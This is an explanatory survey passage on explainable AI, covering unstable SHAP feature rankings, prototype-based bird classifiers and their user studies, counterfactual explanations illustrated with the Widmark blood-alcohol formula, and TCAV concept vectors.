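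This works well for an auditor with a specific suspicion, or for a refused applicant who wants to know whether paying off a debt would help. It is less useful to someone who does not yet know what to ask. Anyone given a list of queries and outputs must still work out the decision rule themselves.

### When two good models rank the features differently

People often use attribution scores to rank features, commonly by averaging the size of each feature's SHAP scores over many inputs. Retraining the model may change this ranking, even if every score is correct for the model it describes.

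Imagine a model that estimates risk from the perimeter and area of a tumour. Both measurements are rescaled to vary around zero by the same amount, and their correlation is 0.98, so they nearly always rise and fall together. Suppose the true risk is perimeter + area. Two training runs might produce these models:

- Model A: 1.1 × perimeter + 0.9 × area
- Model B: 0.9 × perimeter + 1.1 × area

The models are equally accurate, and their outputs typically differ by about 2% of the outputs' overall spread. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by how far its value is from the average, so SHAP ranks perimeter first for model A and area first for model B. Even a model that used 2 × perimeter and ignored area would miss only about 1% of the variation in risk. Someone using these models to learn which measurement matters for the disease would get an answer that depended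 on the training run.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this into a theorem about three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in some order. (This has nothing to do with the scores adding up.)

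Suppose training can produce one model that scores the first of two correlated features higher and another that scores the second higher. This is called the Rashomon property. No ranking of the features can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models, so the order is wrong for one of them.

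Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. The theorem assumes only the Rashomon property and follows almost immediately from it, so its practical importance depends on how often that property holds. If the definitions are read strictly, completeness is also unnecessary, because a stable ranking that declared a tie would still match neither model. The choice between three properties makes sense if a tie counts as declining to answer, and Caraker and colleagues do not count ties as errors when they later compare methods.

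### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on a well-known breast cancer dataset using gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another. The largest perimeter and the largest area among the cells in a sample had a correlation of 0.98. The order of these two features had a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Part of the instability across the dataset came from testing each model on different patients. When they kept the training and test patients fixed, the number of feature pairs with a flip rate above 10% fell from 162 of 435 to 102.

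Gradient boosting makes the problem worse because each tree corrects the errors left by earlier ones. If the first tree happens to use perimeter, less error remains for later trees to reduce by using area. An idealised calculation predicts that when the two features have a correlation of 0.95, the favoured one will appear about ten times as often as the other. In simulations the ratio was only between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on tree depth, but even a small advantage is enough to rank one feature above the other.

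The order of two features in a ranking is unstable only if they are similar in importance as well as correlated. In data from the lending company Lending Club, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the model's output and their order never flipped. Even so, 68% of 77 public datasets had at least one correlated pair with a flip rate above 10%.

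In a simulated lending system, researchers trained 25 versions of a model that used five correlated measures of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of refused applicants, the main reason given for the refusal depended on which version produced the explanation.

### Ways around unstable rankings

A bank could fix the random seed and the data so that training always produces the same model. The ranking would then be reproducible, but the order of two nearly equal features would still be arbitrary and could change the next time the bank updated its data.

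Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores over at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie when the difference is too small to trust. With 25 models, the flip rate fell below 1% in simulated data but was still 30% for perimeter and area in the breast cancer data. Besides requiring more training, the method produces a ranking that describes what models of this kind tend to learn, which may differ from what the model in use has learned. That is reasonable for a scientist interested in tumours, but an auditor who has to account for one model still needs that model's own scores.

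*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) describes a stricter approach, which ranks one feature above another only if all sufficiently accurate models agree on that ranking. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features are ranked and the rest are not. In the experiments, enough rankings remained to be useful. But the method needs a good estimate of the whole set of accurate models, which may be unrealistic for neural networks.

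### Does the worst case matter?

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about how well a reader does on the hardest model in each group, and real models may be easier. It is also unclear how often other negative results apply to real models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that Shapley scores can mislead about which features matter more in arbitrarily many Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false, but these could be a tiny fraction of the functions that training produces.

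Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this by averaging over a simple family of models, *ax*ⁿ − *x*, where *n* is fixed and *a* is drawn from a bell curve. With a suitable baseline, the sign of the score at *x* = 1 disagrees with the direction of the slope for more than a quarter of the models. So failures can be common without elaborate construction, although these models were not trained on data either.

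Whether a model's attribution scores are informative depends on what the reader knows about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the models a reader considers possible and remove those that do not match the output the reader has seen. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the remaining models could behave on other inputs. This definition is easy to meet, since even a small restriction close to the explained input counts.

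SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Its scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A deep enough tree can put any finite list of other inputs into separate tiny boxes and give them any outputs without changing the scores. Explaining more inputs does not help, because a deep enough tree can do the same for any finite number of explanations. SHAP becomes informative if the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth, because that also limits the number of boxes.

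The plain slope has a similar limitation. At *x* = 0.75 it is +1 for *f* and −1 for *g*, so it distinguishes two models that SHAP cannot. But it describes the model only very near the input, and a model with tiny wiggles can have almost any slope at a given point, whatever its overall trend. Günther and colleagues show that slopes are informative if they have a known limit and cannot change too quickly from one point to the next. The reader has to know those limits, and the model's builder has to make sure the model respects them.

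Counterfactual cases can be informative without such limits if they are guaranteed to be the closest cases with a different output. For example, an approved applicant might have an income of 50 and a debt of 5. If the nearest refused applicant has a debt of 10, the model must approve every applicant closer than that. Most software searches for a nearby case without guaranteeing that it is the nearest, so the reader learns the output for only one more input.

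These results concern what a reader can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some models much less likely than others, and they accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful hints for debugging or exploring data. Someone deciding whether to contest a loan refusal needs more than a hint. It would help the bank's applicants to know that the model is a decision tree that applies at most two tests, each on a single feature. No such tree can compute "income minus twice the debt", so knowing this would rule out the false formula, which the attribution scores could not do. The applicants would still need to find out the two thresholds.

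## Bird classifiers that explain by showing similar parts

Because it helps to know what form a model takes, some researchers build models in a form that people can follow, instead of explaining an ordinary network afterwards. For images, a well-known example is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. ProtoPNet compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, and these comparisons also serve as the explanation. Ornithologists and doctors often justify a judgement in the same way, by pointing to a feature and saying what it resembles. (Later sections cover two other kinds of example, minimally changed inputs and influential training cases.)

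### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a new photograph in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network divides the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches and describes each patch with a list of at least 128 numbers.
2. ProtoPNet compares every patch with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. A prototype is also a list of numbers, copied from a patch of a training photograph, so people can look at the patch it came from.
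3. For each prototype, ProtoPNet finds the nearest patch and converts the squared distance *d* between the two lists into a similarity score, log((*d* + 1) / (*d* + ε)). The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. The smaller the distance, the higher the score.
4. Each species gets a weighted sum of the similarity scores, and the species with the highest total wins.

A species' own prototypes start training with a weight of 1, and all the others start with a weight of −0.5. The last stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the model relies less on ruling species out.

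In this invented example, the photograph shows a male cardinal, which is red with a pointed crest. The only other species is the summer tanager, whose male is also red but has no crest. There are three prototypes, and ε is 0.0001.

| Prototype | Squared distance to the nearest patch | Similarity score | Weight for cardinal | Weight for tanager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal's head | 0.02 | 3.93 | 1 | 0 |
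| Cardinal's wing | 0.25 | 1.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Tanager's wing | 0.10 | 2.40 | 0 | 1 |

The cardinal's total is 5.54 and the tanager's is 2.40. A standard formula converts these totals into probabilities of about 96% and 4%. In a real example from the paper, a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 for its head and 4.392 for its wing.

Explaining classifications this way does not reduce accuracy much. ProtoPNet classified between 76% and 80% of birds correctly, depending on the network used to describe the patches. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, and in two of six cases it was more accurate.

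The explanation is faithful in the sense that the model adds up these scores, and anyone can check the addition. But the distances come from a neural network that is as hard to interpret as any other.

### What a match leaves open

Suppose someone edits the photograph of the cardinal to make its head brown but leaves the crest unchanged. If the match with the head prototype depended on the crest, the score would stay at 3.93 and the model would still choose the cardinal. If the match depended on the colour, the distance might rise to 1 and the score would fall to 0.69. The cardinal's total would then be 2.30, and the model would choose the tanager. The original explanation, a red crested head next to another red crested head, fits both possibilities.

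Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) tried to settle such questions in *This Looks Like That, Because ...* by altering photographs and measuring how far the similarity scores fell. They changed the hue, reduced the contrast or saturation, warped the shapes, or smoothed away the texture. If turning a blue bird purple lowers its score for a prototype, hue matters for that prototype.

Some results would surprise someone who had seen only the pictures. One prototype showed webbed feet but responded mainly to their red colour. Another seemed to show a red eye, but the hue mattered little, and black-eyed birds with dark and light stripes around the eye also scored highly. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked very similar, yet one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

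The alterations are not perfectly separate, because smoothing the texture can also slightly change the shape. Nauta and colleagues argue that their scores make the model easier to predict, but they did not test this on people.

A match can also depend on something people barely see. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) trained ProtoPNets after heavily compressing the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files, which leaves faint traces in the images. When the researchers tested the models on uncompressed photographs of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the birds looked almost the same. The models had learned to use the traces, a spurious feature, while the explanations still showed one bird's head next to another.

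In a separate experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues added noise too faint for people to notice, which made a head prototype match a bird's stomach. The model still classified the bird correctly. Deliberately designed noise can fool most neural networks, so the compression result is more worrying in practice. Hospitals, for example, may collect scans from several machines that each leave their own traces in the images. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that people easily spot a bad match on a bird but might not spot one on a medical scan, where they would most like to learn something new from the model.

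### The HIVE experiments

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) developed *HIVE*, a set of tasks for comparing how well different kinds of visual explanation help people. They ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each, or 950 people in all, and tested four methods:

- GradCAM draws a heatmap for a network that is already trained.
- BagNet is a model that draws a heatmap for each class from small regions of the image and chooses the class whose heatmap adds up to the most.
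- ProtoPNet shows matching parts, as described above.
- ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree, where the path at each branch depends on whether the photograph contains a match for one prototype.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct. The researchers left out the names of the classes so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. These are the results for birds:

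| Method | Correct predictions that participants believed | Wrong predictions that participants believed | Correct choices out of four species |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

(The last column covers only birds that the model classified correctly. Guessing would give 25%.)

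With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes or has just been told. Participants found wrong predictions noticeably less convincing than correct ones with ProtoPNet and BagNet, but hardly less convincing with GradCAM and ProtoTree. The study had no group without explanations, because people who saw neither names nor explanations would have had nothing to judge by. It therefore can't show how much of the belief in wrong predictions the explanations caused, since some participants may have been inclined to agree with a computer anyway.

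GradCAM's good result in the distinction task depended on the model being right. When the model was wrong, participants chose the correct species only 26.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. When asked instead which species the model had chosen, they were right 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps therefore helped participants somewhat in identifying the model's answer, even when they barely helped in identifying the correct species.

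ProtoTree's full tree has 511 branching points, which overwhelmed people in a pilot study, so participants made only the last two decisions. They still did little better than guessing. Participants understood how decision trees work, scoring 86.5% on questions about a simple example, so the harder part was probably judging whether a bird matched a prototype.

Kim and colleagues also compared people's similarity ratings with the models' scores. For ProtoTree, they found almost no correlation (0.06). They also report a gap between ratings and scores for ProtoPNet, but the evidence is weaker. Its rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, where a negative number seems to mean agreement, presumably because the best match has rank 1. Neither was statistically significant, but judging from the reported p-values, each correlation used only about ten data points, so the test could have missed even a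 fairly strong relationship.

Participants valued the explanations anyway. For a low-risk task, they would on average choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate. For a high-risk task, the difference had to be at least 10.9 points. They rated their understanding of the methods at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 after learning their scores.

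### Following the sum without following the match

HIVE's participants saw ProtoPNet's prototypes grouped by species but without their similarity scores. ProtoPNet uses those scores to decide between species, so participants could not follow its calculation. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) raise this objection in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. They also consider fine-grained ratings unreliable, because people disagree about what each point on a scale means, and they criticise the rectangles that ProtoPNet draws around matching parts, which can enclose part of a bird when the match is in the background.

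Their own study outlined the matching areas more exactly and split the problem into three questions. It covered six prototype methods and a related method for finding visual concepts, using pictures of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. For ProtoPNet, the results were:

- Participants accepted 65.5% of prototypes as showing a relevant, identifying part of the subject.
- They judged 40.4% of matches between a prototype and a new picture to be similar. The best of the other methods reached only 43.0%.
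- They correctly guessed 96.0% of the model's decisions from its explanations.

People could predict the model well even when most of its matches made no sense to them, because the task could be done without looking at the birds. It showed them the ten strongest matches, each labelled with its class number and a percentage for its strength, and the instructions told them to look at the class numbers. A participant could get the right answer by adding up the percentages for each class. The researchers had also removed pictures for which the ten strongest matches were not enough to reproduce the model's decision.

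The 96% is therefore evidence that people can follow ProtoPNet's final sum, which they had no chance to do in HIVE, but not that they know what makes two patches similar. ProtoPool's sum is harder to follow because each prototype can count towards several classes, and participants correctly guessed only 48.8% of its decisions.

Davoodi and colleagues also explain why the matches can look so poor. The model classifies a bird correctly when the bird is closer to the right species' prototypes than to the others, even if it is not close to any of them. One network sorted cats, dogs and their relatives into seven classes with about 88% accuracy using a single prototype per class, even though the prototypes looked very little like the parts they matched.

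Neither study asked people to predict the model's decision about a new photograph without seeing an explanation. To predict the decision about the cardinal with the brown head, a person would need to know whether colour or shape mattered to the model, and the class numbers would not help with that.

### Examples that help people decide

Examples can be useful even to someone who cannot predict the model. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) asked 501 people to pick mushrooms with the help of a fictitious app. A real image classifier suggested species for each photograph, and participants decided whether the mushroom was edible and whether they would take it. They used one of four versions of the app:

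- One gave no explanations.
- One showed GradCAM heatmaps.
- One showed, for each suggested species, the nearest neighbour of the photograph. This is the known example of the species whose description inside the network is closest to that of the new photograph.
- One showed which named concepts had been important and where they appeared in the image.

Nearest neighbours improved people's decisions the most. All kinds of explanation seemed to help, especially when they gave people a reason to trust a correct classification or doubt a wrong one. But the researchers chose the mushrooms partly so that the explanations would do this, and they themselves judged which explanations looked reassuring and which raised concerns. A real app might produce helpful explanations less often.

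JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes two earlier experiments in which the team found that explanations improved decisions. One involved 410 people online and the other 328 visitors to an art festival, who searched an artificial forest for model mushrooms. Both experiments used an app that combined heatmaps with nearest neighbours. Most visitors who talked to the researchers about the explanations said they had looked mainly at the neighbours, and many had trouble with the heatmaps. Some of the online participants received a general introduction to how the AI worked, but it made no significant difference.

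Examples probably helped because people could compare them with the mushroom in question. If an explanation only highlights the cap, the reader still has to work out what is special about it. A person who sees a photograph of a death cap may notice that its stem is different, even if the model ignored the stems.

Such a photograph also contains information about mushrooms that the model's answer does not. Chen, Feng and colleagues argued that an explanation computed from the model alone cannot give people any information about the true answer that the model lacks. But a nearest neighbour is a photograph of a real mushroom of known species, so it works partly like a page from a field guide. An app that showed a random photograph of each suggested species might have helped just as much. None of the four versions did this, so the experiment cannot show whether people benefited from knowing which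 example the model found closest.

If the field-guide effect explains most of the benefit, people made better decisions without learning much about the model's decision rule. Hase and Bansal's study gives more direct evidence that examples can convey something about a model, because seeing a similar typical case helped people better predict how the model's output would change.

In *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023) gradually uncovered photographs, starting with the regions that an explanation method ranked as most important, and measured how well people recognised the object. ProtoPNet and two heatmap methods performed about equally well. But someone who recognises a shark from its fin already knows what sharks look like, and may have no idea how the model tells sharks from other animals.

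### Prototype studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies mostly support the same conclusions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype model on ten clinicians, who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* reports their average error in three stages:

| What the clinicians saw | Average error |
|---|---|
| The image alone | 23.5 days |
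| The image and the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| The image, the estimate and an explanation with similar parts of other images | 14.3 days |

Only the first improvement was statistically significant. The explanations slightly increased the clinicians' confidence, but some clinicians made larger errors with them than without them. Those who said the explanations had helped tended to be the ones who improved, so their impressions were somewhat informative here. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a modest average benefit. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its answers. They had no training in estimating age by eye, so they had little basis for overruling it.

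*EPIC* (2025) adds prototype explanations to image networks that are already trained. Its users were confident about correct predictions but had trouble spotting wrong ones, much as in HIVE. They did better than chance at identifying which of the two leading classes the model had chosen.

Other researchers are trying to make the prototypes clearer. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users identify prototypes that mix two concepts, such as two parts of a bird, and sort the example patches so that the model can split the prototypes. *Tell me why* (2025) measured how often the examples for a prototype showed the same thing. All the examples for one prototype showed a bird's breast, and 82% of those for another showed a human. A consistent prototype is easier to name, but someone who knows that a prototype shows a breast still doesn't know whether the model responds to its colour or its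 markings.

*DisParQ* (2026) includes a test of the match itself rather than the final sum. Its study showed 120 participants a prototype and a new image with four marked regions, and asked them to pick the region where the model had located the prototype. People can't answer this by adding up scores, but if the prototype is a beak and the four regions are a beak, a wing, a foot and a tail, they only have to recognise a beak. A stricter version would offer several beaks that differ in colour or shape, to test whether people know what the model counts as similar.

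## Teaching a blood-alcohol rule with counterfactual examples

When an explanation shows a similar case, the reader still has to guess which of the shared traits mattered. A counterfactual example narrows this down by showing the smallest change to an input that would change the model's output. (This is different from counterfactual simulation, the prediction test from the first section, which a later section applies to language models.)

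Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested whether people could learn a rule from counterfactual examples. Participants used SafeLimit, a fictional app that calculated whether someone who had been drinking was over the legal limit to drive. The app used a well-known formula instead of a trained model, so we can work out exactly how much of the rule each example reveals.

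### The Widmark formula and its counterfactuals

The Widmark formula estimates the alcohol in a person's blood, in grams per kilogram:

C = A / (r × W) − β × t

Here *A* is the alcohol drunk in grams, *W* is body weight in kilograms and *t* is the time in hours since the first drink. The body eliminates alcohol at a rate β of about 0.15 g/kg per hour. The body factor *r* reflects how much of the body alcohol spreads through, and is usually 0.68 for men and 0.55 for women.

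Suppose the limit is 0.8 g/kg and a man of 80 kg has just drunk 40 g of alcohol, so that there has been no time for elimination. He is under the limit, but changing any one of three details would put him over it:

| Case | Calculation | Concentration (g/kg) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As he is | 40 / (0.68 × 80) | 0.74 | Under |
| With 44 g of alcohol | 44 / (0.68 × 80) | 0.81 | Over |
| With a weight of 73 kg | 40 / (0.68 × 73) | 0.81 | Over |
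| With a body factor of 0.55 | 40 / (0.55 × 80) | 0.91 | Over |

Finding a counterfactual is an optimisation problem. For a model *f* and an input *x*, a program looks for the changed input *x*′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where *d* measures the distance between the two inputs. A common choice divides each numerical change by that feature's typical spread in the data and adds up the results, with any change of category counting as 1.

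Since a program can't try every possible input, it often minimises a single score instead:

λ × (f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

In this version, *f* gives a number, such as the concentration, and *y* is the value to reach. The weight λ sets how heavily missing *y* counts compared with distance. Warren, Smyth and Keane write in *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand* (2022) that the original method uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that lowers the score fastest. For the 80 kg man, each extra gram of alcohol adds 0.0184 g/kg. He is 0.065 g/kg below the limit, so another 3.5 g would bring him to it.

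Gradient descent has trouble with categories. For example, it could return a body factor of 0.625, which puts the man exactly at the limit but matches the value for neither sex in the formula. Another approach is to search stored cases for the nearest one with the opposite outcome. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) gives the example of a drinker who is over the limit and learns that someone similar, who drank about as much over a longer period, stayed under it.

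### The SafeLimit experiment

Warren, Keane and Byrne used the formula to generate 2,000 imaginary drinkers. Participants saw each drinker's sex and weight, how many drinks they had, how long they drank for, and whether their stomach was full or empty.

In the training phase, 127 people recruited online judged 40 drinkers, answering "over the limit", "under the limit" or "don't know". After each answer they saw the app's decision and a message that depended on their group. For example, if a woman was over the limit after four drinks, the counterfactual group read that she would have been under it after three. The causal group read that she was over the limit because she had drunk four, and the control group read only that she was over it. All three groups then judged 40 new drinkers without messages or feedback, and afterward rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust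 in the app on scales from 8 to 40.

| Group | Participants | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The accuracies are averages over the training and test phases. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), which examines whether language models can stand in for human participants, presents them as accuracy on the test alone. The difference matters because participants made their first training predictions before seeing any explanations. However, Warren and colleagues found no significant change in the differences between groups from one phase to the other.

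The counterfactual group scored 4.6 percentage points higher than the control group, or about four more correct answers out of 80. This difference was statistically significant, but the causal group did not differ significantly from either group. Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), also covers two later experiments with 136 and 211 people. Warren concludes from all three experiments that counterfactuals improve understanding and have a slight advantage over causal explanations.

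None of the groups did well. Half of the drinkers were over the limit, so a participant who always answered "over" would have scored 50%. The researchers used only drinkers whose outcome would flip if one detail changed, which tends to leave out the easiest cases.

### Why sex and stomach fullness were easier

Between training and test, participants improved on questions about sex and stomach fullness, but not on those about drinks, weight or duration. This pattern did not differ significantly between the groups, so the explanations don't seem to be responsible for it. Warren and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to track features with few possible values. In the experiment, sex and stomach fullness had two different values each, while weight had 36 and duration had 60.

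How the researchers selected the drinkers suggests another explanation. Each test question told participants which feature to consider, with eight questions per feature. For the questions about sex, the researchers apparently picked drinkers whose outcome would change if their sex were different. The formula gives a woman a higher concentration than an otherwise identical man, so every woman in these questions must have been over the limit and every man under it. Likewise, in the questions about stomach fullness, everyone with an empty stomach must have been over the limit.

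If so, a participant could have answered all 16 of these questions correctly by learning "women are over the limit" and "people with empty stomachs are over the limit", though neither rule is true of drinkers in general. No similar rule works for weight, because a 70 kg person may be over or under the limit. The better results for categories may therefore reflect the selection of cases more than how people understand categories.

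### How little one counterfactual reveals

A counterfactual locates the boundary between two outcomes along one direction only. For men who have just finished drinking, only alcohol and weight matter, and the boundary is the straight line *A* = 0.544 × *W*. The counterfactual for the 80 kg man gives one point on that line, 43.5 g. Someone who saw only this example might conclude that 43.5 g is the limit for every man. They would then think that a 60 kg man who had drunk 40 g was safe to drive, even though his concentration is 0.98 g/kg.

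A counterfactual for the 60 kg man gives a second point, 32.6 g. Two points are enough to draw the line only if the reader already knows it is straight. With *n* features, a straight boundary takes *n* well-placed points. The full Widmark boundary is curved because some of its features are multiplied together. No finite number of points can determine a curve whose shape could be anything.

Even the bank's rule takes more than two counterfactuals to convey. The bank's model would refuse the approved applicant, who has an income of 50 and a debt of 5, if the income fell to 40 or the debt rose to 10. These two counterfactuals reveal both thresholds, but the false formula "approve if income minus twice the debt is more than 30" produces the same two. Telling the rule and the formula apart takes a third counterfactual, from a different applicant. With an income of 100 and a debt of 5, the bank's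 model would refuse once the debt reached 10, while the formula would keep approving until it reached 35.

SafeLimit's examples were less precise than these. The researchers changed the number of drinks in steps of one, duration in steps of 15 minutes and weight in steps of 15 kg. If a woman of 60 kg would have been under the limit at 75 kg, the boundary could be anywhere between those weights. The instructions also did not specify that the examples showed the smallest change that worked, so participants could not rule out a smaller one. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (2025) analyses learners who do know how the examples are chosen, and derives bounds on how many examples they need to identify various kinds of rule.

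SafeLimit's participants also had to combine 40 examples, each about a different person, from memory, but they could draw on what they already knew about alcohol. Most adults know that an extra drink makes a person more likely to be over the limit, so much of what an example taught them was where the limit fell for one drinker.

### When several changes are equally small

The 80 kg man would reach the limit with 3.5 g more alcohol or 6.5 kg less weight. Which change is smaller depends on how we compare grams of alcohol with kilograms of body weight. If we measure proportional change, they are equally small, because each multiplies his concentration by 1.088. Raising the alcohol and lowering the weight by about 4% each would also bring him to the limit, as would infinitely many other combinations. A program that returns a change in only one feature may lead the reader to think that the other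 doesn't matter.

People may also judge the size of a change differently from standard measures. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 crowdworkers preferred the nearest counterfactual by those measures in only 64% of cases. That study was about advice people might act on, where some changes take more effort than others. Someone who only wants to learn the rule has less reason to care about effort.

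One remedy is to show several different counterfactuals. Russell's *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) gives a method for finding them. Seeing several also helps people who want to change a decision, since a single counterfactual may involve something they cannot alter. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on loan applications in which people who explored several counterfactuals understood the system better than people who saw only one.

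### Shared values and ranges

*Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Guéret and colleagues, 2023) uses one target for a whole group of similar cases. The idea came from dairy farmers trying out software for predicting disease. They often saw the same prediction for several similar cows, and a separate target for each cow made it hard to spot a pattern.

In one experiment, 207 people learned to predict whether a model would put someone's income above or below $50,000. For one group, each example had its own target, such as working 45 or 62 hours a week. For the other two groups, examples of similar people shared a target, such as 50 hours, and one of these groups also got a hint that the cases belonged together. On 40 new cases, accuracy was 81.6% with separate targets, 83.9% with shared targets alone, and 83.2% with shared targets and the hint.

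Warren, Guéret and colleagues call the improvement "modest but definite", though the evidence for it is weak. Comparing the three groups directly showed no significant difference. The researchers instead rely on a test for a steady rise across the groups. The group with the hint should have done best, but it averaged slightly lower than the group without it. Participants were already right about 80% of the time in training, which left little room for improvement. Everyone saw some kind of counterfactual, so the study can't show how much people would have learned from the model's answers alone.

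A range can show more than a single point. For the man in the Widmark example, a program could report that he would be over the limit with anything from 44 to 60 g of alcohol at any weight from 70 to 80 kg. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared ranges with single counterfactuals, feature importance scores and no explanation. Its 236 participants estimated house prices with help from a model. While participants could see the model's prediction and any explanation, those given ranges made significantly better estimates than those given no explanation. Single counterfactuals and importance scores brought no significant improvement, but the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another.

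Participants then predicted the model's price for new houses without help, and none of the explanations made a significant difference. Röber and colleagues conclude that little of what people had understood carried over. In a later part of the study, people who had seen ranges were more willing to let the model set the price, at least when they had full information about the house. Their better estimates at the start may therefore have come partly from staying closer to the model's prediction, which they could do without understanding it.

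### Learning and satisfaction

SafeLimit's participants rated statements such as "From the explanation, I understand how the app works." The counterfactual group reported significantly higher satisfaction and trust than the causal group, although their accuracy differed by only 2.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A designer would conclude from these ratings alone that counterfactuals conveyed the rule much better than causal explanations did.

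Compared with the control group, counterfactuals significantly improved accuracy, but not satisfaction or trust. Warren and colleagues worry that a popular explanation could make people trust a system without understanding it better, but they found no sign that counterfactuals had done so here. The causal explanations may have scored poorly because they only pointed to a number already on the screen.

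Kölmel and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a laboratory study where 64 people explored a classifier through counterfactuals. One group could choose which features the program should favour or leave unchanged, another had fixed settings, and a third had settings that varied at random. The three groups understood the classifier about equally well when tested, but people with fixed settings reported the best understanding. Those who controlled the settings reported the most mental effort and frustration, perhaps because experimenting with the program made them more aware of what they did not know.

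## Image classifiers explained by 8, 16 or 32 named concepts

SafeLimit's participants learned about drinks and body weight, which people already have words for. An image classifier receives only a grid of pixel values, so someone has to name what the pixels show. Heatmaps and prototypes leave the naming to the viewer, while concept-based explanations supply names such as "striped" or "has a bed".

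Each concept name needs some connection to the model. Researchers can look for the concept inside a trained network, build a network that must base its predictions on named concepts, or fit a simple surrogate model that predicts the network's outputs from the concepts in a picture.

### Looking for stripes inside a network

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). An analyst can use it to test, for example, whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras.

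1. The analyst collects photographs of striped things and another set of random photographs. In one test, 30 photographs of each concept were enough.
2. The network processes both sets, and the analyst records the activity in one of its layers. Each photograph produces a list of numbers, one per neuron.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of lists with a flat boundary. The direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept vector **v**.
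4. For each zebra photograph, the analyst calculates how the network's score for "zebra" would change if the layer's activity moved slightly in the direction of **v**.

The last step is a directional derivative. If *a* is the layer's activity for a photograph *x*, and *h*(*a*) is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from it, then

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

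Suppose a layer has only two neurons and **v** = (0.8, 0.6). If the zebra score for a photograph rises at a rate of 2 with the first neuron and falls at a rate of 1 with the second, then *S* = 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1. Because *S* is positive, more "striped" activity would raise the photograph's zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive, so it is 0.8 if *S* is positive for 80 out of 100.

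Even a meaningless set of photographs produces a vector. The analyst therefore repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and keeps the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

The results for two widely used networks were mostly what people would expect, such as red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. But the concept "female" was also highly relevant to "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender. In a model that graded diabetic eye disease, a type of aneurysm associated with more severe disease had a fairly high score for mild cases. The model often overrated the severity of mild cases, and the doctor who saw the results said she wanted to tell it to give the aneurysms less weight. Such results are useful to an auditor because the concept's name suggests a possible fault.

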